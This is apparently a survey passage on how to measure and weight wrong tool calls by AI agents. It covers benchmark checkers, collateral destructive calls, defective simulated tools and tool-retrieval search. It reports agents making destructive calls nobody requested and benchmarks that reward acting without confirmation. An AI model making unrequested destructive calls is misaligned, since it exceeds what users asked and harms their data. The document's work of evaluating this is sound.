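Comparing agents by the harm they do requires combining how often they err with how much harm each error does. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding which proposed calls an agent should execute, does this for a single call by multiplying the probability that the call is wrong by the consequence of the error, which gives an expected loss. A payment with a 1% chance of being wrong and a consequence of 1 has an expected loss of 0.01, while a search with a 20% chance of being wrong and a consequence of 0.01 has an expected loss of only 0.002. An agent should therefore be surer of a payment than of a search before going ahead.

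An agent with a lower error rate can still cause a greater total loss. For example, two agents might each make 1,000 calls, where a destructive error causes a loss of 100 units and any other error causes a loss of 1.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 20 | 50 |
| Destructive errors, at 100 each | 5 | 0 |
| Other errors, at 1 each | 15 | 50 (all misread data) |
| Total cost | 515 | 50 |

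Agent A is right 98% of the time and Agent B is right 95% of the time, but A's errors cost about ten times as much in total. Five wrong calls account for 97% of A's cost.

The result doesn't depend much on the figure of 100. If a destructive error has a weight of *c*, A's total is 5*c* + 15, which exceeds B's 50 whenever *c* is greater than 7. A's total is 150 with Sharma and colleagues' weight of 27 for irreversible actions that reach other people, and 60, only slightly worse than B's, with their weight of 9 for irreversible actions that affect only the user.

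The comparison depends much more on how many of A's errors are destructive. Just one would make A worse, bringing its total to 100 + 19 = 119. But if only 0.8% of A's errors were destructive, matching the share of irreversible calls in Anthropic's sample, A would average 0.16 destructive errors per 1,000 calls. Its expected cost would then be about 36, less than B's. An evaluation therefore has to count destructive errors directly, and 1,000 calls may be too few to tell the agents apart when these errors are so rare.

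The example also assumes that misread data does no further harm, which is often false. If Agent B misreads a search result and takes the wrong event's identifier, it may then call the right tool, `delete_event`, but delete the wrong appointment. If five of B's 50 misreadings each led to a destructive call that did 100 units of harm, B's total would rise to 550, more than A's.

Some evidence suggests that early errors do spread in this way. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by the sixth call in a chain, a model's own earlier mistakes have reduced its capability by roughly 70% compared with an error-free history. Strict scoring can exaggerate this damage. An agent that has gone off course can't work out the values in the reference answer, so a grader that requires an exact match marked all 869 affected steps wrong. When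 Noorain and colleagues graded each step by the state the agent was actually in, the estimated damage was smaller but didn't disappear.

In coding, the most damaging mistake may come well before the agent edits a file, so blaming the edit for the whole loss can miss where the error began. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates an unfinished run's chance of success at successive steps. In a task on the plotting library Matplotlib, 9 of 32 attempts succeeded from the point where the agent had just read the relevant code. One step later, the agent had decided that the problem lay elsewhere, and 0 of 32 attempts from there succeeded. In a task on the Requests library, the success rate fell from 6 in 16 to 2 in 24 while the agent was testing a wrong explanation, ten steps before it applied the wrong fix.

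The costs are judgments, and people differ on them. A co-author of Waghmare and Sufi's study, working with AI suggestions, agreed with the study's draft ratings for only 75 of 148 tools. Calls that only read data can also be risky. When Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of groups of tool calls from 1 to 10, retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Showing one patient's file to another changes nothing in the database, but nobody can undo it. If B's misreadings were of that kind, a cost of 1 each would be far too low. If evaluators publish the number of errors of each kind as well as a weighted total, a hospital and a software company can each apply their own costs.

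## How are wrong tool calls measured, and what do benchmarks miss?

Most benchmarks identify errors by comparing the agent's calls with a reference, a list of calls that the benchmark's developers consider a correct solution. Benchmarks can compare the text of the calls, their results, or the data they leave behind, and each method misses different mistakes.

### Three generations of checks

*CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) divides these checks into three generations. The oldest parses the agent's call and the reference call into trees containing the function's name and its arguments, then compares the trees, so differences in spacing don't matter. In the dentist example, the reference would be `update_event` with the appointment's identifier and 4 PM, and a call to `create_event` would fail. But an agent that moved the appointment in some other acceptable way would fail too.

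Later benchmarks execute the call instead of only checking its text. The newest ones run a whole sequence of calls on a simulated service and compare the final state with the state that the reference calls produce. If an agent books the same dentist appointment twice, the comparison reveals an extra calendar entry, but an agent that produces the right calendar through different calls still passes.

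This check covers only the end of the sequence, so it can miss the effects of earlier calls. Suppose an agent creates a second appointment and invites the dentist's receptionist, then notices the mistake, deletes the new entry and moves the old one. The final calendar is correct, but the receptionist has received an invitation and a cancellation.

### How BFCL checks a turn

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark of tool calling, compares final states in its multi-turn tests. Each of the 200 conversations in these tests has four versions: a base version, one with a missing function, one in which the user leaves out some information, and one with a very long context. The agent works with eight simulated services, such as a file system, a messaging service and a trading account, which have 128 functions in total.

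Kovalenko and Redchych read the checker's source code. After each user turn, it does the following:

1. It decodes the model's output into calls and drops any step that it can't decode.
2. It executes the model's calls in order on one copy of the services, and the reference calls on another.
3. It compares the public data of the two copies, skipping attributes whose names begin with an underscore, a programmers' convention for internal data.
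4. It checks that every result the reference calls returned also appears among the results the model has received so far, in any order.

The turn passes if both comparisons succeed. It fails automatically if the reference contains a call and the model made none. The code also has a check on the order of the calls, but it is inactive.

These rules don't penalize extra calls. An agent can delete a file and recreate it, or read the same inbox four times, and score as well as one that made only the reference calls. The checker also cannot access internal data. For example, the file system stores its current folder in a private attribute, so an agent that moves to the wrong folder passes unless a later call exposes the mistake.

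An agent that asks before acting scores worse on BFCL than one that doesn't. The benchmark's user is a fixed script that never answers questions, so a model that asks "Shall I delete it?" and waits makes no call and fails if the reference has one. In the base version, 322 of the 734 reference turns contain at least one destructive call, none of which follows a confirmation, and only three turns expect no call.

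Some of those requests are so explicit that a question would only annoy the user, but the score still discourages caution. Kovalenko and Redchych had previously trained small models to confirm before making destructive calls, which lowered multi-turn accuracy on BFCL by about 1.5 points. The training also led to two to four times as many extra write calls, but the score did not reflect this increase.

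### Adding effects to the score

CAREFUL-Bench uses BFCL's conversations and checker, and adds a second score that accounts for what each call did. Computing that score requires knowing the effect of each of the 128 functions, which BFCL's descriptions don't include.

Kovalenko and Redchych found most of the effects by running the functions and comparing the state before and after each call, including the internal data that BFCL skips. They used the calls in the 800 reference solutions and in 4,388 logged conversations with six models, plus 2,041 successful test calls of their own. The logged conversations added realistic mistakes. A function counts as a write if any successful call changed the state, and as a read otherwise. They also repeated the test calls to see which writes are idempotent.

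This method found 79 reads and 49 writes, 16 of which are not idempotent. Surprisingly, `rm`, which deletes a file, is idempotent because the second attempt fails harmlessly, but `cp`, which copies one, is not. The method can only find effects that the simulator includes. For instance, calling `contact_customer_support` changes nothing in the simulation, but in reality somebody would have to read the message.

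Deciding whether a write is destructive takes judgment. Kovalenko and Redchych use the definition of "destructive" from their office and shop simulation, extended to cover overwritten files and physical actions such as braking a car. The two authors and two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each applied this definition independently. Their agreement on the writes, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. All four agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. These are some of the writes they disagreed on.

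| Function | Reason for calling it destructive | Who did |
|---|---|---|
| `echo` | It can overwrite a file's contents | Both models |
| `create_ticket` | Support staff receive the ticket | Both models |
| `rmdir` | It deletes a folder, though an empty one | Both humans |
| `mv` | The file disappears from its old location | One human |
| `unfollow_user` | It changes another person's list of followers | One human |
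| `pressBrakePedal` | It acts on a vehicle | One human |

The two models come from the same company and gave the same label to 48 of the 49 writes, so a majority vote would in effect count that label twice. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore classify a function as destructive if any annotator did, which gives 24 destructive functions. These include `mv`, although they cite their earlier hand labelling of `mv` as destructive as an example of how error-prone that labelling was.

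The scoring program replays the log of a finished BFCL run call by call in the simulator, alongside the reference solution. It counts collateral destructive calls (destructive calls that aren't in the reference), repeated non-idempotent writes, needless reads and failed calls. Under the new score, a conversation succeeds if it passes BFCL's checker and contains neither a collateral destructive call nor a repeated non-idempotent write. The program doesn't use a language model, so anyone can reproduce each count from the log. The program's results matched BFCL's own on all 800 reference solutions.

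### What changes when effects count

The table shows both scores for the base version, as percentages of the 200 conversations.

| Model | BFCL score | Effect-aware score | Collateral destructive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0 | 62.5 | 48 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5 | 68.5 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0 | 54.5 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 46.5 | 30 |

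Llama-xLAM-2-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, loses 14.5 points. This means that BFCL scored 29 of its 200 conversations as fully correct even though the model had made a destructive call that wasn't in the reference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 loses only 2.5 points and moves into first place.

Its lead over xLAM-2-3B in this table is one conversation, well within the variation between two runs of the same model. The average over all four versions is clearer, with Sonnet falling from 64.9 to 59.1, Llama-xLAM-2-8B from 70.1 to 53.6, and xLAM-2-3B from 58.1 to 48.4. The two xLAM models lose most in the version where a needed function is missing.

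The two rankings of the 11 open models tested are almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Most of these models' scores are so far apart that losing a few points doesn't change their order, though the two xLAM models at the top do swap places. BFCL's score is therefore a reasonable guide to which open models are generally better at calling tools, but a poor guide to how often a good one does something destructive that nobody requested. Kovalenko and Redchych's $100 budget for commercial models covered only Haiku and part of the tests for Sonnet, so the results don't include Anthropic's larger models.

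The number of collateral calls depends heavily on which functions count as destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych rescored the same runs with several definitions of "destructive", this time adding up all four versions.

| Who set the boundary | Destructive functions | Collateral calls, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Collateral calls, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author alone | 16 | 70 | 97 |
| Majority of the first author and the two models | 17 | 119 | 186 |
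| Second author alone | 21 | 145 | 158 |
| Any of the four annotators | 24 | 201 | 256 |

Haiku's count nearly triples between the first row and the last. Most of the difference comes from `mv` and from `echo`, the function models use most often to write files. The ranking of models hardly changes, and Llama-xLAM-2-8B loses at least 14 points under every boundary. So the comparison between models is fairly robust, but a figure such as "201 unrequested destructive calls" means little without the list of functions counted as destructive.

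### When several answers are right

CAREFUL-Bench still relies on a single reference solution. If an agent creates a file in the wrong folder and then removes it, the removal counts as a collateral destructive call, even though the agent was right to clean up.

Such problems are common in tool-calling benchmarks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts read the complete records of 496 tasks from four benchmarks and decide whether the agent had done what the user wanted. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks (18.5%).

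| Benchmark | What determines the verdict | Tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Final database and statements in the answer | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | A language model, which looks for expected claims | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Structure of the calls and final state | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | A language model, which judges the whole run | 95 | 30.5% |

BFCL failed some agents for punctuation, or for data differences unrelated to the task. It is therefore sometimes too strict and, as the collateral calls show, sometimes too lenient. These errors don't cancel out in an estimate of how often an agent picks the wrong operation, because BFCL labels both a harmless punctuation difference and a real misrouted call a "state mismatch".

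τ²-Bench made both kinds of mistake as well. In one task, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the benchmark required the text "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another, a customer wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without making the returns and passed, because the expected database was also unchanged.

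A language model used as a judge can accept different routes to the same goal, but it makes scores less stable. When Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model, the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of this variation comes from the agent, which doesn't act identically each time, and part from the grading, since a language model writes new criteria for each task on every run. Their audit is limited because it tested only one model on each benchmark. It also introduces a competing benchmark, Tool-Veritas, so they have an interest in finding faults in the others.

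A tool choice that differs from the reference often has little effect on the task. In *TabAgent*, Levy, Shlomov and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to replace the large model GPT-5.4 in shortlisting tools for an agent. Their reference for each task is the set of tools used in one successful run, so any other tool that would have worked counts as wrong. They judged that 93% of the classifier's errors in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, had minimal or low impact. In these cases the classifier either left out an optional tool or confused two similar endpoints (individual operations of a web service).

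Only the remaining 7% were real errors, in which the shortlist lacked a tool that the task needed. Levy and colleagues link these errors to operations that are rare in the training data, including some with the most serious effects, such as deleting something or sending a message instead of drafting it.

The 93% figure applies to shortlists and would be too optimistic for calls that an agent executes. Levy and colleagues count confusion between similar endpoints as low-impact partly because an agent can try the highest-ranked tools in turn until one works. That is fine for searches, but if the first tool deletes an appointment and the second moves it, the agent will have deleted an appointment it was supposed to move. The researchers also tested the classifier in a running agent, which completed 27.1% of 24 tasks, compared with 29.2% when GPT-5.4 chose the shortlist. With so few tasks, the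 true difference could be more than 15 points in either direction.

In tasks with many steps, a fixed reference distorts the results even more. Noorain and colleagues explain why their strict grader marked every call after an agent's first mistake as wrong. In their tasks, each tool turns one number into another using constants that the agent can't see, and a rule about odd and even numbers determines which tool comes next. An agent that picks the wrong tool gets a different number from the one in the reference, and each later step then has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching the reference.

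The agents had 580 opportunities to return to the reference and never did, but the expected number of lucky returns was only 0.0058. An agent that corrects a fifth of its mistakes would have produced exactly the same data as one that never corrects any. The same problem affects estimates of how much a mistake harms later calls. Noorain and colleagues define this severity as

*π* = 1 − *P*(correct | after a mistake) / *P*(correct | no mistake so far)

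Strict grading makes the numerator zero, so *π* is 1 for every model that makes mistakes, however well it copes with them.

When Noorain and colleagues graded the same logs by the number the agent actually held, which they call conditional-on-state scoring, severity fell to 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.32 for ALLaM 2 7B. The estimates are rough, with an 89% interval from 0.07 to 0.50 for ALLaM, and come from two small models on artificial tasks. Conditional scoring can also miss wrong answers, because an agent can continue flawlessly from a wrong number. A test of a real agent therefore also needs to check the final state.

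### Do the simulated tools work?

All of these methods rely on the benchmark's tools working as described. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) checked 34 state-changing tools in four benchmarks. They turned each tool's description into testable conditions and compared these with the tool's code or behavior. They confirmed seven defects in tools and one in a grader.

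The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records. When an agent submits a change to a record, such as a new order, the software replies that it has accepted and executed the request, but it never changes the record. The paper describes this simplification, but the agent can't know about it. The grader takes the reply as evidence that the agent acted. The published success rates for such tasks, which reach 71.33%, therefore measure how often agents sent the expected request, and the benchmark can't detect any unexpected effect on a patient's record.

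In τ²-Bench, a tool called `refuel_data` adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. According to its description, the line must be active, but the code that checks this is disabled. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 test sequences in which the agent suspends a line, adds data to it and reactivates it. The benchmark gave all of them full marks, but failed all of them after the researchers repaired the tool. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers this defect, and nobody knows how often agents trigger it.

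Bellibatlu and colleagues give a rate for only one of the four benchmarks, AgentDojo, which covers attacks on agents. At least 5 of its 25 state-changing tools don't behave as described, and the true number may be higher, because the researchers' checker missed most of the faults they planted to test it. One of the five, `cancel_calendar_event`, is supposed to remove an event from the calendar, but the event still appears in listings and searches. An agent that checks the calendar afterwards could conclude that the cancellation failed and try another tool, which would look like a wrong call in the log.

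### Testing one's own catalog

Public benchmarks don't measure how often a company's own agent will confuse its own tools. The company can estimate this with a small test, if the test concentrates on the confusions that would do serious harm.

The first step is to choose pairs of tools that resemble each other but differ in how much harm a wrong call can do. Comparing names and descriptions identifies similar tools, and running each tool in a sandbox shows what it changes and whether it matches its description. `update_event` and `delete_event` are a good pair, as are a tool that drafts an email and one that sends it. Two tools that search the same calendar are a lower priority because confusing them does little harm.

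Each pair needs requests that differ in one relevant detail. "The dentist can't see me at 2 tomorrow, make it 4" requires `update_event`, while "The dentist can't see me tomorrow, I'll book again next month" requires `delete_event`. The requests should not contain words from the tools' names, since an agent can match those without understanding the request.

A test works best when it defines the correct outcome as a condition on the data. For the first request, the calendar must contain exactly one dentist appointment tomorrow, at 4 PM, with its notes and guests intact and everything else unchanged. The test then accepts any sequence of calls that produces this result. It should also record the state after each call, including outgoing messages, to catch effects that later calls conceal.

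In *ToolFailBench*, Soni tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks and found that models with similar overall scores fail in different ways, which a single accuracy figure would hide. Two models of nearly the same size, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, differed by 89 percentage points on tasks where the agent should have answered without a tool. Soni's four types of failure include skipping a tool and ignoring its result, but not choosing the wrong tool.

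*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, has separate categories for wrong endpoints and misused parameters. For wrong endpoints, it records whether a run contained any, with one example. To estimate cost, a company also needs to know which tool the agent called, which one it should have called, and how often it made that mistake.

A table comparing the intended tool with the tool the agent called provides this. In this invented example, a company makes 100 requests for each of three calendar tools. It uses Sharma and colleagues' weights for actions that affect only the user, which are 1 if the action can be undone and 9 if it can't. Each cell shows the number of calls times the weight of one such call.

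| Intended tool | Called `update_event` | Called `create_event` | Called `delete_event` | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `update_event` | 90 × 0 | 8 × 1 | 2 × 9 | 26 |
| `create_event` | 3 × 1 | 97 × 0 | 0 × 9 | 3 |
| `delete_event` | 1 × 1 | 0 × 1 | 99 × 0 | 1 |

The agent chose correctly in 286 of 300 cases, or 95.3%, and its errors carry a total penalty of 30. Two mistaken deletions account for 18 of that. Accuracy counts every error equally, but in the table, deleting an appointment that should have been moved carries nine times the penalty of moving one that should have been deleted.

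Real users don't make equal numbers of each request, so the rows need weights. If *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of requests that need tool *i*, *p*<sub>*ij*</sub> the share of those in which the agent calls tool *j*, and *c*<sub>*ij*</sub> the cost of that call, the expected cost per request is

*C* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p*<sub>*ij*</sub> *c*<sub>*ij*</sub>

If 60% of requests are to move an event, 35% to create one and 5% to delete one, this gives 0.6 × 0.26 + 0.35 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.167, or 167 per 1,000 requests. With equal shares the result would be 100, because the test would contain too few requests of the kind the agent handles worst. Both figures depend heavily on two deletions, so the company would want many more requests for that row before relying on them.

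A real table needs more columns, for runs where the agent asked a question, made no call or called an unrelated tool. The harm from a wrong call may also depend on the intended tool. If the agent creates an event when it should have deleted one, the old appointment remains and the user may turn up for it. The intended tool can also change during a task. Once an agent has created a duplicate appointment, the right call is `delete_event` on the duplicate, so that call belongs in the bottom row as correct.

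Ordinary tests may not be enough to find dangerous mistakes. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) planted faults in ten multi-agent systems running on GPT-4.1 mini and checked whether various sets of tests detected them. In one customer service system, for example, a fault removed the rule that the agent answering general questions must not change seat bookings. In 177 cases, the fault allowed an agent to make a call that the original system forbade.

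Of these 177 faults, a random sample of tests caught 40%, tests of whether each agent completes its tasks caught 50%, and a set modelled on a developer's quick checks caught 56%. These three sets stand in for common practice. A fourth set, which explicitly tried to provoke every forbidden combination of agent and tool, necessarily caught all the faults, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted only those that these attempts could expose. The fourth set was also much larger, which explains some of the gap. But it makes sense that the ordinary sets missed many faults, since a test that asks an agent a question about baggage is unlikely to make it change a seat.

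These faults were in the systems' permissions and wiring, not in the model's choices, but a company can use the same method to check its calendar test. In the sandbox, it can make `update_event` delete the event, then rerun all the requests. If they all still pass, the test would also miss an agent that calls `delete_event` by mistake.

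## How is the right tool found in a catalog of thousands?

The search that produces a shortlist can lead to a wrong call by missing the right tool, which the model then can't call, or by returning it alongside others that look almost the same.

### From request to shortlist

Many systems build the shortlist in four steps:

1. Before any request arrives, an embedding model turns each tool's description into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions.
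2. When a request arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too.
3. The software compares the request's vector *q* with each tool's vector *t*, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, *q*·*t* / (|*q*||*t*|), and ranks the tools by this score.
4. In some systems, a slower model called a reranker then reads the request together with each of the highest-ranked descriptions and reorders them. The agent's model sees the first *k* tools.

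An older method, BM25, scores each description by the words it shares with the request, and rare words count for more. It uses no vectors.

Recall at *k* is the share of the needed tools that appear among the first *k* results. Completeness at *k* is stricter, because a task scores 1 if all its needed tools appear among them and 0 otherwise. Moving the dentist appointment takes both `search_events` and `update_event`, so a shortlist with only one of them has a recall of 50% and a completeness of 0.

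Recall can be high while completeness is low. If a search finds each needed tool 90% of the time and its misses are independent, it finds all the tools for a three-tool task 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time, and for a ten-tool task 35% of the time. Real misses are probably not independent, since a vague request can make several tools hard to find at once. For three tools, completeness could range from 70%, if no task has more than one miss, to 90%, if the misses always coincide.

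If a task needs one particular tool, the agent's success rate is at most the search's recall multiplied by the model's accuracy in choosing that tool when the search returns it. With 90% recall and 95% accuracy, the agent succeeds at most 85.5% of the time, and wrong arguments can lower this further.

### How well general search models do

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, tested existing search models on ToolRet, a benchmark they built by merging 34 datasets into 7,615 tasks and a catalog of 43,215 tools. Each task pairs a request with the tools its original dataset lists as correct.

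The table gives percentages for the first ten tools, averaged over ToolRet's three groups (web services, code functions and apps with plain-language descriptions).

| Search method | Recall | Completeness | Completeness with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model | 21.7 | 16.2 | 29.3 |
| ColBERT, a neural model for text passages | 24.6 | 18.7 | 26.7 |
| BM25 | 28.4 | 22.2 | 39.0 |
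| NV-Embed-v1, a large embedding model | 41.8 | 32.1 | 43.4 |
| NV-Embed-v1 with the best reranker | 44.5 | 34.1 | 48.9 |

NV-Embed-v1 does well on ordinary search benchmarks, but in two thirds of these tasks its top ten results lacked at least one needed tool. ColBERT did worse than simple word matching. Reranking didn't reliably help, and one reranker, MonoT5, lowered NV-Embed's completeness from 32.1% to 28.1%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the search models struggle because the requests share few words with the descriptions of the right tools, and because the models learned to find passages that answer a question rather than tools that carry out a request.

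The last column is too optimistic because it relies on a hint that a deployed agent wouldn't have. The hint is a sentence describing what kind of tool to look for, and GPT-4o could see the right tools when writing it.

Poor search also lowers the agent's success. On one part of ToolBench, an older benchmark, GPT-3.5 completed 62.0% of tasks when given the tools the benchmark's developers had chosen, but only 50.6% when given tools found by the search model bge-large.

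Shi and colleagues then built a training set of more than 200,000 requests. Each comes with its right tools and ten wrong ones that a search had ranked highly. For each right tool *t*, training increases

*e*<sup>sim(*q*, *t*)</sup> / (*e*<sup>sim(*q*, *t*)</sup> + Σ *e*<sup>sim(*q*, *w*)</sup>)

where sim is the similarity score and the sum runs over the wrong tools *w*. The fraction approaches 1 as the right tool's score rises above the others, so the search model learns from the very tools it is likely to confuse. Agents that used the retrained search models had pass rates 10% to 20% higher.

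### Better descriptions, and a fairer answer key

Some tools are hard to find because their developers wrote very little about them. In *Tools are under-documented*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used language models to write, check and refine fuller descriptions of the tools in ToolRet. They called the resulting benchmark Tool-DE, and Lu and colleagues (2026) renamed it Tool-REX. According to Paper Notes' summary of the paper, the new fields cover what each tool does, when to use it and its limitations, along with a few tags. Lu, Huang and colleagues also trained an embedding model and a reranker on the fuller descriptions, and the two models set new records on both ToolRet and Tool-DE.

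It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the descriptions alone. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested untrained search models on the expanded descriptions, using nDCG at 10, a score out of 100 that rises when the right tools are nearer the top. BM25, which matches words, scored 39.4, compared with 36.5 in Shi and colleagues' test with hints. NV-Embed-v1, an embedding model, scored 40.3, compared with 42.7. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have set up the search differently, but it suggests that longer descriptions help word matching more than they help at least some embedding models.

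Expansion can also harm tools that don't receive it. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index* (2026) reports that when only some tools in a catalog have example requests in their searchable text, the search finds the others less often. If a company takes its examples from past use, tools that nobody has used yet become harder to find. On two catalogs, the drop was much smaller when the added text was documentation instead of requests.

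Other work changes the request instead. Users rarely phrase requests in the language of tool descriptions, so *ToolDreamer* has a language model describe a hypothetical tool that would suit the request, then searches for real tools that resemble it. This improved results on ToolRet with both word matching and embedding models. Splitting a request into parts may help more. When Zhu and colleagues searched separately for each step of a task, a small embedding model gained 12.6 points. This gain is an upper bound, because the language model that split the requests was told which tools were right.

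Zhu and colleagues' main finding is that ToolRet scores every search model too low. The benchmark accepts only tools from the original dataset, although the merged catalog contains many others that do the same thing. For a request to list historical events on a certain date, it accepts `QueryHistoryToday` and counts four equivalent tools as wrong.

They had language models look for equivalent tools and found at least one for 67.9% of the individual steps. Accepting these as correct raised the scores of the eight untrained models by 6.5 points on average. It also reduced the lead of Lu and colleagues' trained embedding models over their untrained versions. The smaller model's lead fell from 6.4 to 4.5 points, and the larger model's from 7.2 to 3.8. So 30% to 47% of the apparent gain came from learning which of several equivalent tools the benchmark counted as correct.

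The new answer key could be wrong in places, because a language model judged equivalence from the tools' descriptions and nobody ran the tools to compare their effects. If the model treated two operations with different effects as equivalent, the benchmark would count a dangerous mistake as correct. Agents on 568 ToolBench tasks did slightly better with the substitutes than with the original tools, which is reassuring, though indirect, evidence that the key is sound. Even with this more generous key, the best search model put a complete set of tools in its top ten for only about 54% of tasks.

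### Short and ambiguous requests

The requests in such benchmarks are often longer and more precise than what people type. *ToolSense* (Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company SAP, measured how much this matters for a newer kind of search. A developer gives each tool its own token, a new "word" in a language model's vocabulary, and trains the model to produce that token, first from the tool's description and then from a request. The trained model itself contains the index of the catalog, so the search doesn't compare vectors.

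Hathidara and colleagues trained several versions of the small model Gemma 3 4B on 46,980 tools. They also generated 500 short requests at three levels of ambiguity, from requests that fit one tool to broad goals that fit four or more. A search succeeds if any fitting tool is among the first 50 results.

| Search method | Detailed requests | Short requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, best version on short requests | 95.3% | 44.4% |
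| Gemma, worst version on short requests | 90.8% | 27.1% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 47.0% | 55.6% |
| BM25 | 27.8% | 32.4% |

The trained models' success fell by at least half, while the ordinary methods improved slightly. A company that tested only with detailed requests would have chosen the wrong system.

Training on short requests closed most of the gap. It raised one version's score from 43.8% to 87.8% on short requests but lowered it from 95.7% to 86.6% on detailed ones. The 87.8% is partly due to the similar style of the training and test requests, which the same generator wrote.

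But when the retrained model was given a tool's token and a multiple-choice question about what the tool does, it was right 26.0% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. The original version scored 55.4% after training on the tool descriptions, but only 31.4% after training to search. Training taught the model which phrases go with which token, at the expense of what the tools do. Such a search can work well on familiar wording but fail when one verb in the request changes.

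### Searching more than once

A single search has to find every tool the task needs using only the user's first sentence. An agent can instead search, read the results and search again. *ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. The catalog contains the functions of about 16,000 tools. Each search returns five descriptions, and the model has up to eight turns before it must name the tools it would use.

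In the first part of training, the model could search only one category at a time, such as sports or finance. This made the results similar, so the model had to learn to tell them apart. The rest of the training used the whole catalog.

In training, the model makes five attempts at each task, and a search earns credit only if it finds a needed tool that the attempt hadn't already found. The credit is (1 − *m*) / *s*, where *m* is the share of the five attempts that found the tool and *s* is the standard deviation across the attempts, scored 1 if they found it and 0 if they didn't. If only one attempt found it, *m* is 0.2, *s* is 0.4 and the credit is 2. If four found it, the credit is 0.5, and if all five did, the credit is zero because there is nothing left to learn. The final choice of tools affects training only in attempts that have found all the needed tools, which keeps the model from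 learning to guess.

| Model | F1 | Exactly the right tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 9.8% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 51.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 40.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 56.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without this training | 56.0% | 36.9% |

(F1 combines the share of needed tools that the model chose with the share of its choices that were needed.)

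Qwen2.5-7B improved because it got better at recognizing the right tools among its search results. Before training, its searches found 72.4% of the needed tools, but its answers included only 11.0%. After training, its searches found 68.0% and its answers included 51.1%.

Equivalent tools count as wrong here too, so all of these figures are probably too low. The ranking may be more reliable, and it puts a trained four-billion-parameter model close to much larger commercial ones. The training also improved results on AppWorld, which has 457 functions for everyday apps. With Qwen2.5-7B choosing the tools and GPT-5 mini writing the code to use them, the share of completed tasks rose from 13.3% to 33.4%.

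### Why "archive" and "delete" end up side by side

Dai and colleagues note that many tools are similar in meaning but different in function. Ordinary search handles such tools badly. Suppose, for example, that a user asks an agent to archive last month's newsletters, and similarity depends 90% on the topic and 10% on the operation. These weights are invented, but most of the words in a typical description do concern the topic.

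| Tool | Topic match | Operation match | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `archive_email` | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| `delete_email` | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| `archive_project` | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

The right tool ranks first, but the destructive one is just behind it and far ahead of the tool that shares the right tool's verb. If the user instead writes "Get last month's newsletters out of my inbox", both email tools partly fit the wording. If the operation match is 0.5 for archiving and 0.4 for deleting, the scores are 0.95 and 0.94, and a small difference in how the developer phrased the two descriptions could reverse the order.

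The usual measures don't penalize a search for returning a similar but wrong tool alongside the right one. If the top ten results include `archive_email`, recall is 100%, even if `delete_email` is there too. Better topic matching makes the problem worse, because it replaces irrelevant tools, which the model would ignore, with tools that act on the same emails. And if the search misses `archive_email`, `delete_email` may be the closest tool the model is given.

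*Multi-Field Tool Retrieval* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to comparing a request with a tool's entire description at once, which overlooks the tool's separate aspects. It instead matches the request against each part of the documentation separately, so a system can give the tool's operation more weight than it would have in one long text. A reranker could in principle also give the operation more weight, since it reads the request and the description together. Neither method helps if the description omits what the tool does to the data.

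### How long should the shortlist be?

A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right tool, but it also contains more wrong ones. Recall measures only whether the right tool is included, so a search that returned the whole catalog would have perfect recall.

Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, correct for this by comparing a search with a random draw of the same length. If *N* is the size of the catalog, *R* the number of relevant tools and *K* the number shown, the chance that a random shortlist contains at least one relevant tool is

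*P*<sub>rand</sub> = 1 − C(*N* − *R*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

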